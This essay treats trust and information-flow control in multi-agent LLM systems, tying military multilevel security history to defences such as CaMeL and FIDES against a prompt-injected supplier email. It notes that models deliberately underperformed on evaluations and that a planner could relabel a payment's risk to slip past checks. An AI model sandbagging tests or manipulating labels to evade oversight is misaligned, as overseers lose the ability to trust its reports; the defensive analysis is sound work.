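Trust between agents affects what they tell each other as well as what they may do. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had one agent ask another for help with a task. The second agent held sensitive data and was supposed to release only what the task needed. If a project manager's agent asks what the team costs, for instance, the total payroll is enough and a list of names and salaries is too much. They wrote 19 scenarios, set in a company, a deep-sea excavation and a colony on Mars, and ran 1,488 conversations using four models and three agent frameworks (the software that passes messages between agents). In each conversation they set the data holder's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. With the AgentScope framework, the data holder disclosed too much in this share of conversations:

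| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Some of this rise comes from the study's design, because the trust setting controlled how strictly the data holder guarded its data and how much detail it added. The size of the rise and the differences between systems are more informative. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12 percent of conversations when run on the AgentScope framework but in 38 percent on AutoGen, so the choice of framework could matter as much as the trust setting. Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to excessive disclosure 41 percent of the time, about twice the rate for open attempts at impersonation.

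Xu and colleagues also report that higher trust made agents more successful at their tasks, which is the other half of the paradox. This claim has less support because the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to its disclosure rates.

They tried two defences. Splitting each secret among several data holders, so that none could reveal it alone, cut Llama's rate at the highest trust setting from 71 to 38 percent, but raised it at the lowest setting from 5 to 15 percent. They attribute the rise to the extra messages, which their strict measure counted as slight exposure. Adding a guardian agent that checked messages before they went out cut the rate at the highest setting from 71 to 36 percent. A lot of leakage remained with either defence. A router can avoid part of the problem by giving each executor only the data its subtask needs, whatever its score.

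### Capability and copies

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes on most tasks, but it is also more dangerous if it pursues the wrong goal or follows an attacker's instructions. Trust levels are about harm, so ability alone doesn't qualify a model for the riskiest work. Test results don't settle whether a model will behave safely. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models deliberately did worse on evaluations or noticed that they were being tested. Developers therefore measure alignment separately from ability. OpenAI, for example, reran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its owner, commonly treat the most capable model as the least trusted one.

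An owner might hope to make up for doubts about one model by using several. *Copies* of a model help very little with this, because they make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far forecasting agents were wrong about the same questions. Between agents running the same model, the correlation ρ of their errors was 0.68, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. The number of independent forecasters that *n* such agents are worth is

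$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which gives 1.4 for ten agents. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 percent. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, and ten agents were then worth 2.2.

The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. Suppose two models each miss 1 percent of fraudulent invoices. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same invoice in 1 of 10,000 frauds. With a correlation of 0.68, both miss it in about 68 of 10,000, and with 0.40, in about 40. The correlations for invoices could well be different. An attacker who writes the email can make shared misses more likely by testing it against the model beforehand, since a text that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

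Using a model from a second company only partly reduces the risk that both models make the same mistake. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is. A fixed rule that compares two account numbers, or a person with a telephone, is less likely than a second model to fail on the same occasions as the first.

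Correlation between copies helps with rating, because one copy's record is good evidence about another with the same version, instructions and tools. If any of these changes, the owner should be wary of relying on the old record.

### Constraints in place of trust

If the company can't establish that the full agent is reliable enough for large payments, it can cap the size of the payments the agent makes alone. With a failure chance of one in 42 and a check that costs 10 euros, the agent can reasonably pay bills of up to about 400 euros without a check. Above that, the check costs less than the expected loss. The cap limits the possible loss per payment to an amount justified by the agent's record, though it doesn't make the agent more accurate. The company also needs to cap the daily total, because a hundred payments of 400 euros come to 40,000 euros.

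Other constraints work the same way. A bank connection that pays only existing suppliers removes the risk from new account numbers, and an overnight delay makes a payment reversible for a few hours. An owner can impose any of these today, whereas a record of 4,800 flawless payments might take years to build. So a router should choose a combination of executor and constraints that is safe enough for the subtask. The US Defense Department faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when it had to decide how secure a computer should be before users with different clearances could share it.

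### The 1985 risk index

The answer in the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) is a subtraction. One scale rates the least cleared user of the system, and another rates the most sensitive data on it:

| Rating | Least cleared user | Most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
| 1 | No clearance, but permission to see sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive but unclassified, such as financial data |
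| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
| 4 | Top Secret, ordinary background investigation | Secret, with extra categories |
| 5 | Top Secret, special background investigation | Top Secret |
| 6 | Access to one category | Top Secret, with one category |
| 7 | Access to several categories | Top Secret, with several categories |

A category is an additional restriction, such as a ban on showing a file to foreign nationals. The table leaves out a few combinations. A category also adds a point to sensitive unclassified and Confidential data, and Secret data in two or more categories rates 5. The scale jumps from 3 for Secret to 5 for Top Secret because losing Top Secret data would cause "exceptionally grave" damage rather than serious damage.

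The risk index is the data rating minus the user rating. If the result is zero or less, the index is 0, or 1 if the system holds a category that some users may not see. The index then determines the minimum class of computer, on a scale that runs here from C2, which has basic access controls and records who did what, up to A1, whose design comes with a formal proof:

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
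|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2, or no minimum for a dedicated system | The same |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 to 7 | No class is sufficient | No class is sufficient |

An environment is closed if the people who write the application software have sufficient clearance and the organisation controls changes well enough to keep malicious code out. Otherwise it is open.

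If a computer holds Top Secret data with no categories and its least cleared user has a Confidential clearance, the index is 5 − 2 = 3. The computer must then be class B3 in an open environment or B2 in a closed one. If even one person without a clearance gets an account, the index rises to 5. According to the guidance, protection at that level was beyond the technology of the time, so the organisation has to add guards, locked rooms or administrative controls, or remove the account.

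Users' clearance may therefore fall short of the data's sensitivity, as long as a more secure system makes up for the gap. For the index, the DoD Computer Security Center also counts as a user anyone who receives output from the system or supplies input to it, unless a responsible person reliably reviews that output or input. In the supplier job, whoever sent the email is therefore a user.

Suppose the company ran everything on one system. The sender rates 0 and the company's financial data rates 1, so the index is 1 and the system has to be B1. If the contracts form a category closed to outsiders, the data rating rises to 2 and the requirement rises to B2. If the contracts are instead on a separate server that only authorised staff can use, every user of that server rates at least 1 and may see the category, so the category no longer counts and the index falls to 0. The local model in the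 supplier job is in this position, provided that someone reviews what leaves the server. Splitting the system reduces the risk more than using a better machine would, and it costs less.

The index, though, only compares who might see data with how sensitive the data are, so it gives the same result for a program that can read a bank balance and one that can empty the account. A router would need a second scale for what an executor can change. The guidance partly acknowledges this, noting that many systems need extra protection for data integrity even when the index is 0.

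### Risk as expected damage

A fixed scale also treats near misses and wild violations alike. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a joint project of IBM and the Defense Department, argued that rigid rules drive organisations to grant exceptions that nobody adds up, or to give people access to nearly everything. They proposed to calculate the risk of each request:

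$$\text{risk} = \text{value of the information} \times \text{probability of unauthorised disclosure}$$

The value grows tenfold with each level of sensitivity in their worked example. The probability depends on a "temptation index", which compares the level of the data, *d*, with the clearance of the reader, *s*:

$$TI = \frac{10^{\,d-s}}{11-d}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-TI}}$$

Temptation rises steeply when the data are worth more than the reader's clearance covers. Even with equal levels it is higher for more valuable data, and it never reaches zero, because Cheng and colleagues regard no one as completely trustworthy. For a document at level 5, worth 100,000 units of damage, the formulas give:

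| Reader's clearance | Probability of a leak | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8% | 4,800 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 5,600 |
| 4 | 21% | 20,900 |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |

The traditional rule lets the first two readers in and turns away the other two. On this scale, the reader at level 4 is a much smaller risk than the reader at level 3. (The full model adds a second probability, for slips of the tongue, which depends on how much the reader needs the information.)

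The owner then sets a soft and a hard boundary for risk. The system allows access below the soft boundary and refuses it above the hard one. Between them, it allows access with precautions, such as closer auditing or a sandbox, and charges the user for the risk. With the soft boundary at 6,000 and the hard one at 50,000, the reader at level 4 gets the document and pays 14,900 units, the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary. Owners can change the boundaries as conditions change. Cheng and colleagues imagine a brokerage that accepts more risk during a market crisis, when lacking information would cost it more than a leak.

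Each exception uses up part of an employee's personal risk budget, which works like a credit card limit. A fund manager who occasionally needs the details on one company can get them without permanent access to every file. Managers later compare each employee's results with the risk they used, and adjust the limit. Since nobody can exceed their limit, the budgets together cap the risk that the organisation takes on through exceptions. Cheng and colleagues also consider a market in which employees trade units of risk.

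Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about the future. That is a fair defence of the bands, which only need requests to be ranked correctly. Budgets add the probabilities up, so they also need the values to be accurate. In the worked example, the estimated chance of a leak is at least 4.7 percent, even when someone with the highest clearance reads the least sensitive file. That minimum comes from the constants in the formula, not from any record of leaks. An organisation that deducted these estimates from risk budgets could use up the budgets on harmless reading. Cheng and colleagues built the calculation into a prototype of System S, a large data-analysis system at IBM, but give no evidence that it reduced leaks or improved decisions.

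### Fixed classes and graded risk in the supplier job

For payments, the company can use expected loss instead of the risk of disclosure. Say it sets the soft boundary at 10 euros, the price of the accountant's check, and the hard boundary at 1,000 euros. The agent's failure chance is one in 42, so a bill for 200 euros carries an expected loss of about 5 euros, and the agent pays it. A bill for 5,000 euros carries about 119 euros, which is between the two boundaries. The agent may schedule the payment, but the bank holds it overnight and the system charges the 109 euros above the soft boundary to the agent's budget. The invoice for 48,000 euros carries about 1,143 euros, which is above the hard boundary, so it goes to the accountant. With a budget of 500 euros a month, the agent can schedule four payments of 5,000 euros. A fifth would exceed the budget, so it also goes to the accountant.

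The fixed rule that sends every payment above 1,000 euros to a person is cruder, and it would interrupt the accountant for all five of those payments. But graded risk depends on an estimate of how likely a mistake is, which can be wrong, and the fixed rule needs no such estimate. The estimate of one in 42 comes from postage bills. If the true chance of a mistake is one in five when a stranger announces new bank details, a payment of 5,000 euros carries an expected loss of 1,000 euros and should not have been in the band.

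The two approaches suit different subtasks:

| Subtask | Fixed class | Graded risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Only executors without tools | Adds little, since the reader can't act |
| Check the contract | Only on the company's server | Could let a cloud model see one harmless clause, at a charge |
| Change the supplier record | Every change goes to the accountant | A corrected postcode passes, a new account number doesn't |
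| Pay | Everything above 1,000 euros goes to the accountant | Depends on amount, payee and record |
| Reply | Every message to an outsider needs approval | A thank-you note passes, a message that quotes prices gets a check |

Fixed classes make most sense where one mistake is ruinous or where an attacker can influence the risk estimate, as with text from strangers and new account numbers. Graded risk is more useful for frequent, moderate risks, such as ordinary payments to known suppliers, where the company has enough past cases to estimate the probability. A company can combine the two by using the fixed rule to decide which executors are eligible and the budget to decide how often one of them may act without a check.

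System S made a similar distinction, but between people and programs. Only people could use a risk budget to see data above their clearance. The programs that analysed the data followed strict rules in the tradition of the Bell–LaPadula model, the classic formal model of multilevel security. An untrusted program could not read data above its own label or write to a lower one. A manager can ask an analyst why a risk was worth taking and then reduce that analyst's limit. But a faulty or malicious program might mislabel a secret and pass it on to everyone, so Cheng and colleagues gave programs no discretion.

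## What multilevel security teaches about flows between levels

Even when every subtask goes to a suitable executor, confidential information can leak through the results that executors pass on. In the supplier job, the local model reads the confidential contract on the company's own server and reports to the planner. The planner then briefs the full agent, which writes the reply. If the report quotes the contract's prices, they can reach whoever sent the email, even though no executor opened a file it wasn't entitled to open.

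The strict rules that System S imposed on its programs come from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who published them in 1973 at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government.

### No reading up, no writing down

At the time, military staff often needed a separate computer for each level of secrecy. Paul Karger, then with the US Air Force, described logging off a Confidential system, crossing a yard to another hut, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a Secret system, more than a dozen times a day. One shared machine would have been more convenient, but a Defense Department task force concluded at the end of the 1960s that nobody could yet build one that would protect secrets from uncleared users (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

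Bell and LaPadula gave every program and every file a level and set two rules:

- No reading up: a program can't read data above its own level.
- No writing down: a program can't write to a level below its own.

The ban on reading up is the ordinary rule for paper files. The ban on writing down was new, and it deals with Trojan horses, which are useful programs with a hidden function. Suppose an outsider writes such a program and an administrator with a Secret clearance runs it. The program can read whatever the administrator can and copy it to a file the outsider can open. The ban on reading up doesn't prevent this, because the administrator is cleared to read those files. The ban on writing down stops the leak by blocking the copy, even if nobody has found the hidden function.

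Owners of language models can't reliably predict what a model will do after reading a malicious document, but the two rules don't require them to. A local model that has read a Confidential contract can't send anything to a planner at a lower level, regardless of what prompted the attempt.

The rules restrict programs but not people. In Neumann's retrospective *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024), the veteran programmer Tom Van Vleck points out that a cleared person can memorise a secret, log out, log in again as an unclassified user and type it in. Vetting is supposed to prevent this.

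### The same rules upside down

In 1975 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity, meaning how reliable the data is. Under his rules, a program can't read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. On a heart monitor, for instance, the everyday software can read the calibration settings but can't change them.

In the supplier job, the email has low integrity and the supplier record has high integrity, so a program that has read the email can't write to the record. This rule stops an injected instruction. Taking away the reader's tools did not stop a false account number, but this rule does, because the reader's summary inherits the email's low integrity and so can't reach the record. But the rule also blocks honest suppliers' new account numbers.

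Windows has used a version of Biba's rules since Vista. Internet Explorer and anything it downloaded ran at a low integrity level, so they couldn't alter most files. But they could still read those files, so a malicious download could steal their contents.

A company that wants to protect both secrecy and integrity needs a separate label for each. With a single scale for both, the bans on reading up and reading down would together confine every program to its own level. Neumann reports that the requirements conflict even with two labels, and that enforcing both strictly tends to break existing applications.

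### Labels as a lattice

Military labels are more complicated than a ladder, because they combine a level with a set of compartments for particular subjects. Bellovin (2005) asks in a set of lecture slides which clearance is higher, Secret with access to submarines or Top Secret with access to planes. Neither is, because each covers something the other doesn't. With *L* for the level and *C* for the set of compartments, the order is

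$$\langle L_1, C_1\rangle \le \langle L_2, C_2\rangle \quad\text{if and only if}\quad L_1 \le L_2 \ \text{ and } \ C_1 \subseteq C_2.$$

Data can flow from one label to another only if the second is at least as high in this order. Any two labels also have a join, the lowest label to which both can flow:

$$\langle L_1, C_1\rangle \vee \langle L_2, C_2\rangle = \langle \max(L_1, L_2),\; C_1 \cup C_2\rangle.$$

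A report that draws on both of Bellovin's examples is therefore Top Secret and belongs to both compartments.

Dorothy Denning showed in 1976 that an order and a join of this kind are enough to track information through a whole system. Her axioms require a finite set of labels, an order of permitted flows, a lowest label from which data can go anywhere, and a join for every pair of labels. Together these form a lattice. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats the axioms as the theoretical foundation for the other models. The output of any computation gets the join of its inputs' labels, so a program can determine the label without analyzing the computation. The number of possible labels grows quickly with the number of compartments. The multilevel version of the Multics operating system had 8 levels and 18 compartments, which allow 8 × 2¹⁸ labels, or about 2.1 million.

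Integrity fits into the same lattice with its order reversed, so a combination is only as reliable as its least reliable input. With three levels of secrecy and two of integrity, the supplier job looks like this:

| Data | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Internal | Trusted |
| The supplier's email | Internal | Untrusted |
| The contract | Confidential | Trusted |
| The result of comparing email and contract | Confidential | Untrusted |
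| The supplier record and the payment order | Internal | Must be trusted |
| The reply | Public | Either |

The result of the comparison is labeled with the join of the email's and contract's labels, so it is as secret as the more secret of the two and as unreliable as the less reliable. Even if the result is the single word "match", it is too secret for the reply and too unreliable for the payment order. Strictly applied, the rules let the company compare the account numbers but not act on the answer. They also forbid the reply itself, because the agent that writes it has read an Internal email and would be writing to a Public one.

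The result of the label arithmetic is reasonable, though, because a hidden instruction in the email could have produced the word "match", and a corrupted model could leak a contract term through its choice of words. An honest answer would carry the same labels, so someone needs the authority to change them.

### Labels that only rise

An early system called ADEPT-50 raised labels automatically. Under its high-water mark rule, a file took on the highest level that its user had open. If someone writing a Confidential document looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary becomes Confidential. It becomes Secret when a colleague with a Secret report checks a spelling, and Top Secret when someone preparing a Top Secret briefing consults it. Most of the staff can then no longer use the dictionary.

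Later systems often raised the label of the running program instead, which caused problems that compartments made worse. A program that has read a file on cryptography and then one on nuclear weapons labels everything it writes with both, and it can no longer write to the temporary files it created earlier. Some components accumulated so many labels that no user had the clearance to read their output. Builders then exempted these components from the rules, so the part of the system that everyone had to trust kept growing.

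A planner that collects every executor's results is in the same position. After the supplier job, its label is Confidential and untrusted, and if it then looks up a postcode, the postcode gets that label too. Starting a fresh planner for each job stops labels from carrying over between jobs, but they still accumulate within a job.

### Exceptions to the rules

Declassification, the authorised lowering of a label, is the usual way to let information flow to a lower level. Lipner, who worked on multilevel systems for much of his career, describes a Navy trial of secure email, the Military Message Experiment, in which a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable. Answering messages was a common difficulty. In a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine, Lipner explained that to answer a Secret email, a user logged in at Top Secret had to log out and back in at Secret, or make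 an exception to the model's rules.

The holes were "trusted processes", programs exempt from the rules. Lipner writes that systems without them were unusable, but the exceptions undermined the model's soundness. Bell and LaPadula had proved that a system that starts in a secure state and follows the rules stays secure. McLean (1987) argued that the theorem deserved less confidence than it got. His counterexample, System Z, obeys both rules but lets a user read any file by having it temporarily relabelled to the lowest level. Bell objected that his model didn't allow label changes, and McLean answered that it didn't forbid them either. The field settled the dispute by adding a requirement called tranquility, under which labels never change, or change only in ways the security policy permits.

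Risk-based routing can easily reproduce System Z. If the planner may revise a subtask's risk class, it can mark the payment as low-risk and send it to the full agent. The log will still show that every subtask went to an executor with a sufficient trust level.

A declassifier's safety depends on what it can release. One program might tell the planner only whether the account number in the email matches the one in the contract. If the number has ten digits, extracting it by guessing takes about five billion attempts on average. If the program also reports whether the contract's number is higher or lower than the guess, 34 attempts are enough. A declassifier that releases a written summary is much harder to assess, because someone has to decide whether the text gives away a secret. Steven Bellovin argues in a comment for Neumann that multilevel systems can't do without trusted guards, and that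 the guard's problem is about meaning, which labels don't capture. In the late 1990s he tried to build such a system at AT&T to protect sensitive internal data. He gave up because it needed guards everywhere, written by too many people for him to be sure the guards were correct.

Raising an integrity label takes similar authority. When the accountant phones the supplier on the number in the contract and confirms the new account, that call makes the account number trusted, which nothing in the email could have done.

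### Channels nobody designed

The rules cover reading and writing, but programs can also communicate by other means. Butler Lampson described such covert channels in 1973, and Van Vleck wrote in 1990 that every shared resource is a channel. For example, a program with access to a secret file can speed up the processor to signal a 1 and let it slow down to signal a 0, while a program at a lower level watches the speed. On modern processors this can carry tens of bits per second.

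Since nobody could close all the channels, the Defense Department aimed to limit them to about one bit per second. At that rate a one-megabyte image takes three months to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key takes two minutes. Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the department's criteria, told Neumann that he didn't agree with the threshold and that his colleague Roger Schell had simply thought it up. Van Vleck thinks the only valid limit is zero, because a single bit can reveal whether a particular person ever spoke to a grand jury.

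Refusing a request can also leak information. Suppose a ship carries a secret cargo and a clerk without clearance tries to book the same space. If the system refuses, the clerk learns that something is on board. If it accepts, the ship is double-booked. American systems dealt with this by recording a cover story, such as engine spares for Cyprus, along with the real cargo. British systems answered "classified", which was easier to build but revealed that there was a secret.

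Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter standard in 1982, called noninterference. It ignores the means of communication and asks only whether secret inputs make any difference to what an uncleared user sees. For a program *P* that always gives the same output for the same input, and any two starting states $M_1$ and $M_2$,

$$M_1 =_L M_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(M_1) =_L P(M_2),$$

where $=_L$ means that the two states look the same to the uncleared user. If they look the same before the program runs, they must look the same afterwards. Very few practical systems meet this standard, and many shouldn't. A login page has to respond differently to a right and a wrong password, so it always reveals something about the password.

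### What the choice of executor reveals

A router that decides by content fails the noninterference test if outsiders can see its choice. Suppose 5 percent of requests are sensitive, and the router keeps 90 percent of these on the user's device, along with 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, 45 sensitive and 95 harmless ones stay on the device. An observer who sees a request stay there can raise their estimate of the chance that it is sensitive from 5 percent to 45/140, or 32 percent. With a perfect classifier, the chance would be 100 percent, so a better classifier makes this leak worse.

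A looser standard from 1986, nondeducibility, requires only that the observer can't rule out any possibility with certainty. This router meets that standard, since it sometimes keeps and sometimes sends out both kinds of request. Critics rejected nondeducibility because it lets the observer guess with 99 percent certainty.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* addresses the same problem in shared hardware. The paper traces leaks to dynamic allocation, in which the system divides resources among levels according to demand, and proposes static, delayed or manual allocation instead. Static allocation carries over well to routing. If every contract question goes to the local model, whatever the contract contains, the choice of model reveals only that someone asked about a contract. A router could imitate delayed allocation by changing its assignments only at fixed times, and manual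 allocation by letting a person make them. It could also send a dummy request to the cloud whenever the real one stays local, but the operator would then pay for a cloud call on every request.

Response times can also leak information. If ordinary invoices get an answer within a minute and suspicious ones wait a day for the accountant, a thief can tell from the delay that their email has raised suspicion. Sending all replies at five o'clock would hide the difference, but ordinary suppliers would have to wait too.

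### When approved systems are connected

Under the 1985 risk index, a class B3 computer in an open environment could hold Secret data and serve users without clearance. Another B3 computer could hold Top Secret data and serve users cleared to Confidential. In each case, the gap between the data and the least cleared user is three points. Connecting the two computers at the Secret level creates the cascade problem. Top Secret data can leak down to Secret in one machine, cross the link, and leak to an uncleared user in the other. The gap is now five points, which is too wide for any class of computer, even though both machines' approvals are still valid.

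The same thing can happen in the supplier company. Suppose it has approved the local model to read Confidential contracts and write Internal notes, after testing that it leaves out prices. It has separately approved the full agent to read Internal notes and write to outsiders. Neither approval covers the path from the contract to the outsider, which exists as soon as both executors can open the same folder. In *Security notes*, Yodaiken (2007) reports Bell's general point, from an essay on the government and software security, that two systems can each meet a security level but fail to meet it once connected.

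Feedback causes further trouble. Take an encryption device that combines two secret inputs, $H_1$ and $H_2$, with a random key *R* and publishes the result:

$$\text{output} = H_1 \oplus H_2 \oplus R$$

A device might publish $H_1 \oplus H_2 \oplus R$, where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are secret inputs, $R is a key, and ⊕ combines values bit by bit so that applying the same value twice cancels it out. The device also sends the key to the intended recipient through a secret output. It is provably secure on its own, but if someone connects the key output to the second input, then $H_2 = R$, the key cancels out, and the device publishes $H_1$ in plain form. Under several formal models, a system built from secure parts is guaranteed to be secure as long as no output returns as an input. Planners often feed one executor's result back to another for correction, so a company that routes work this way can't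 rely on that guarantee.

### What the field built and who bought it

From about 1980 to 2005, the Defense Department spent several billion dollars on research into multilevel security. Its 1983 criteria, known as the Orange Book, defined security classes up to A1. Companies were expected to start with the lower classes and work their way up, but few did. Lipner lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them repeat evaluations of the same product. Only 15 were at B2 or above, and four reached A1. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers didn't need mandatory labels and wouldn't use them. That year Lipner cancelled the high-security system he had led at Digital Equipment, which was most of the way to A1, because too few people wanted to buy it.

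Britain's Royal Air Force got less than it paid for when it spent ten years and £500 million on a stores system meant to handle both boot polish and nuclear bombs. The system's designers built two databases with a one-way link between them. After the Cold War, almost all the Secret data turned out to be manuals that never changed, so the air force put them on a CD and locked it in a safe.

The veterans disagree about how much of this was worth doing. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into blind alleys, including mandatory security. Bellovin calls multilevel security a dead end. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* cites the problems of high development costs and few users. Neumann, who worked on Multics from 1965, still hopes for modest systems on better hardware. Bell's view, according to Winkworth, in *Everything I Needed to Know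 About Security I Learned in 1974*, is that the principles have hardly changed since 1974, and that apart from one covert channel attack on Multics, the field produced nothing fundamentally new until he retired in 2005.

Bell and Lipner can both be right, because the analysis of how secrets travel has held up well, while the attempt to enforce its rules inside one general-purpose computer mostly failed. Lipner's judgement is credible because much of the work he considers a failure is his own. He explains that the systems were painful to use and that separate computers became cheap. Most government systems now run at a single level, with guarded links or one-way connections between networks. Even a one-way link needs some traffic in the other direction to confirm that messages have arrived, so the US Naval Research Laboratory built a device that delays these confirmations at random to make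 them hard to use as a signal.

The same economics apply to routing, since running a second copy of a model with different permissions costs little. Using several executors that each handle one kind of data, with a few well-checked links between them, therefore looks more promising than using one agent that handles everything and tracks the labels.

### Documents and tasks

Subtasks are harder to label than documents. A contract has an owner who can label it once, and the label will probably still be right next year. A subtask has no such owner, since the planner may have written it a second ago. Its risk also depends on who requests it, which the wording may not show. "List the suppliers who changed their bank details this month" is a routine request from an auditor, but a thief could use the list to choose targets.

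Document labels are less stable than this contrast suggests. The location of food stores can become sensitive just before a war. A submarine's speed and reactor output are Top Secret at sea, but the instruments that show them can't be Top Secret in port, or maintenance crews couldn't work on them. The military could treat such changes in sensitivity as exceptions, but they are normal for tasks.

Risk also doesn't combine the way labels do. The join of two labels is never lower than either label, but adding a step to a job can make it safer. For example, paying an invoice is less risky after a call to the supplier. Two tasks that are harmless separately may also be harmful together, whereas the join of two harmless labels is always harmless.

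Commercial data also raise a problem of scale. Bellovin asks whether a website that has to keep each customer's data from every other customer would need a compartment for everyone on the planet. The supplier company would need one for each supplier. An agent that compared two suppliers' prices would then carry both compartments and couldn't write to either supplier.

The company would do better to label its data than its tasks, because where data came from and who may read it don't depend on what someone wants to do with it. Each task's risk still has to be judged separately, but labels can inform that judgement. For example, Claude Code's checker doesn't see the output of tools, but with a label reading "from an outside email", it could learn where an account number came from without seeing the email's text.

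## Separating agents that handle untrusted or private data

A system can protect the planner from instructions hidden in untrusted text, such as a supplier's email, by not letting the planner read it. The planner then has to work without knowing what the text says. Several systems published since 2023 do this, and most of them use labels to decide which texts to withhold from the planner.

### Two models and a controller

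*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes building an assistant from two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and has access to tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools, and the designer assumes that it may go rogue at any moment. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them and stores each untrusted text under a name such as VAR1. To summarise an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise it as VAR2, and show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model sees neither the email nor the summary. It may see the quarantined model's output only if the controller can verify it, for instance when the answer has to be one of a few fixed categories.

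The reader in the supplier job is already a quarantined model, and Willison's rule covers how its output is handled. If the reader's summary goes to the planner, which has tools unlike the reader, an instruction hidden in the email can reach the planner through the summary.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and it fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can still persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

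The supplier email exposes another gap. Suppose the privileged model plans to read the email, extract the account number and pay. Hidden instructions can't change those steps, but a false account number still reaches the payment. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and Willison welcomed it as a repair of his design. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program:

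```
email   = read_email("supplier")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account number?", email)
pay(account, 48000)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model like any other function. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, every value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that uses the tags to allow or deny the call. Here the tag on `account` shows that it came from the email, so a policy that accepts only account numbers from the contract blocks the payment. An untrusted value stays untrusted after passing through the quarantined model. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such agents, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address is still untrusted.

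Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) rates its security well above that of filters and protective prompts. However, *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL on the same benchmark and found it significantly slower than those lighter defences, because its model has to write a program, while an ordinary agent only picks a tool.

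### The supplier email in FIDES

CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out. That is awkward for the supplier job, where the right next step depends on whether the account numbers match. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner decide as it goes along. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the planner's context an integrity label and a confidentiality label, and hide only those results that would make either label more restrictive. The job might run like this:

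1. The employee's request enters the planner's context as trusted text. It includes the amount, 48,000 euros.
2. The planner calls the mail tool, and a wrapper around the tool labels each field of the result. The mail server's timestamp is trusted, while the subject, text and attachment are untrusted. FIDES moves the untrusted fields into variables, so the planner sees a date and some names such as `#read_email_0.body`.
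3. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the email announces new bank details and permits only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The answer goes into another variable, which the planner then opens.
4. The planner has the quarantined model extract the account number, which stays hidden. A small program compares it with the number in the contract and returns another yes or no. The planner opens that too and learns that the numbers differ.
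5. The planner proposes a payment. FIDES checks whether the decision to pay came from a trusted context and, if the owner's policy demands it, whether the account number is trusted.

A payment to the number in the email fails the last check, and the company can pass it to the accountant. A payment to the number in the contract succeeds if the bank is on the list of permitted readers for that number. The thief can still make the quarantined model produce false output, but that output can't put a new account number into the payment, so at worst the money goes to the supplier's old account.

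Steps 3 and 4 bend the rules, since the planner's context now contains two untrusted answers, one of them derived from a confidential contract. Costa and colleagues handle this by adding a type to each label. Types are in order of how much information they can carry:

$$\text{yes/no} \;\sqsubseteq\; \text{choice from a fixed list} \;\sqsubseteq\; \text{free text}$$

The owner can then write a policy that lets an untrusted yes or no influence a payment but not untrusted free text, because one bit can't hold an instruction. However, the labels don't record how many bits have come in, because the join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label. After 200 yes/no questions, the planner has taken in as much information as a 25-character text, but the label hasn't changed. An attacker could hardly spell out a command that way, but could steer a long series of decisions.

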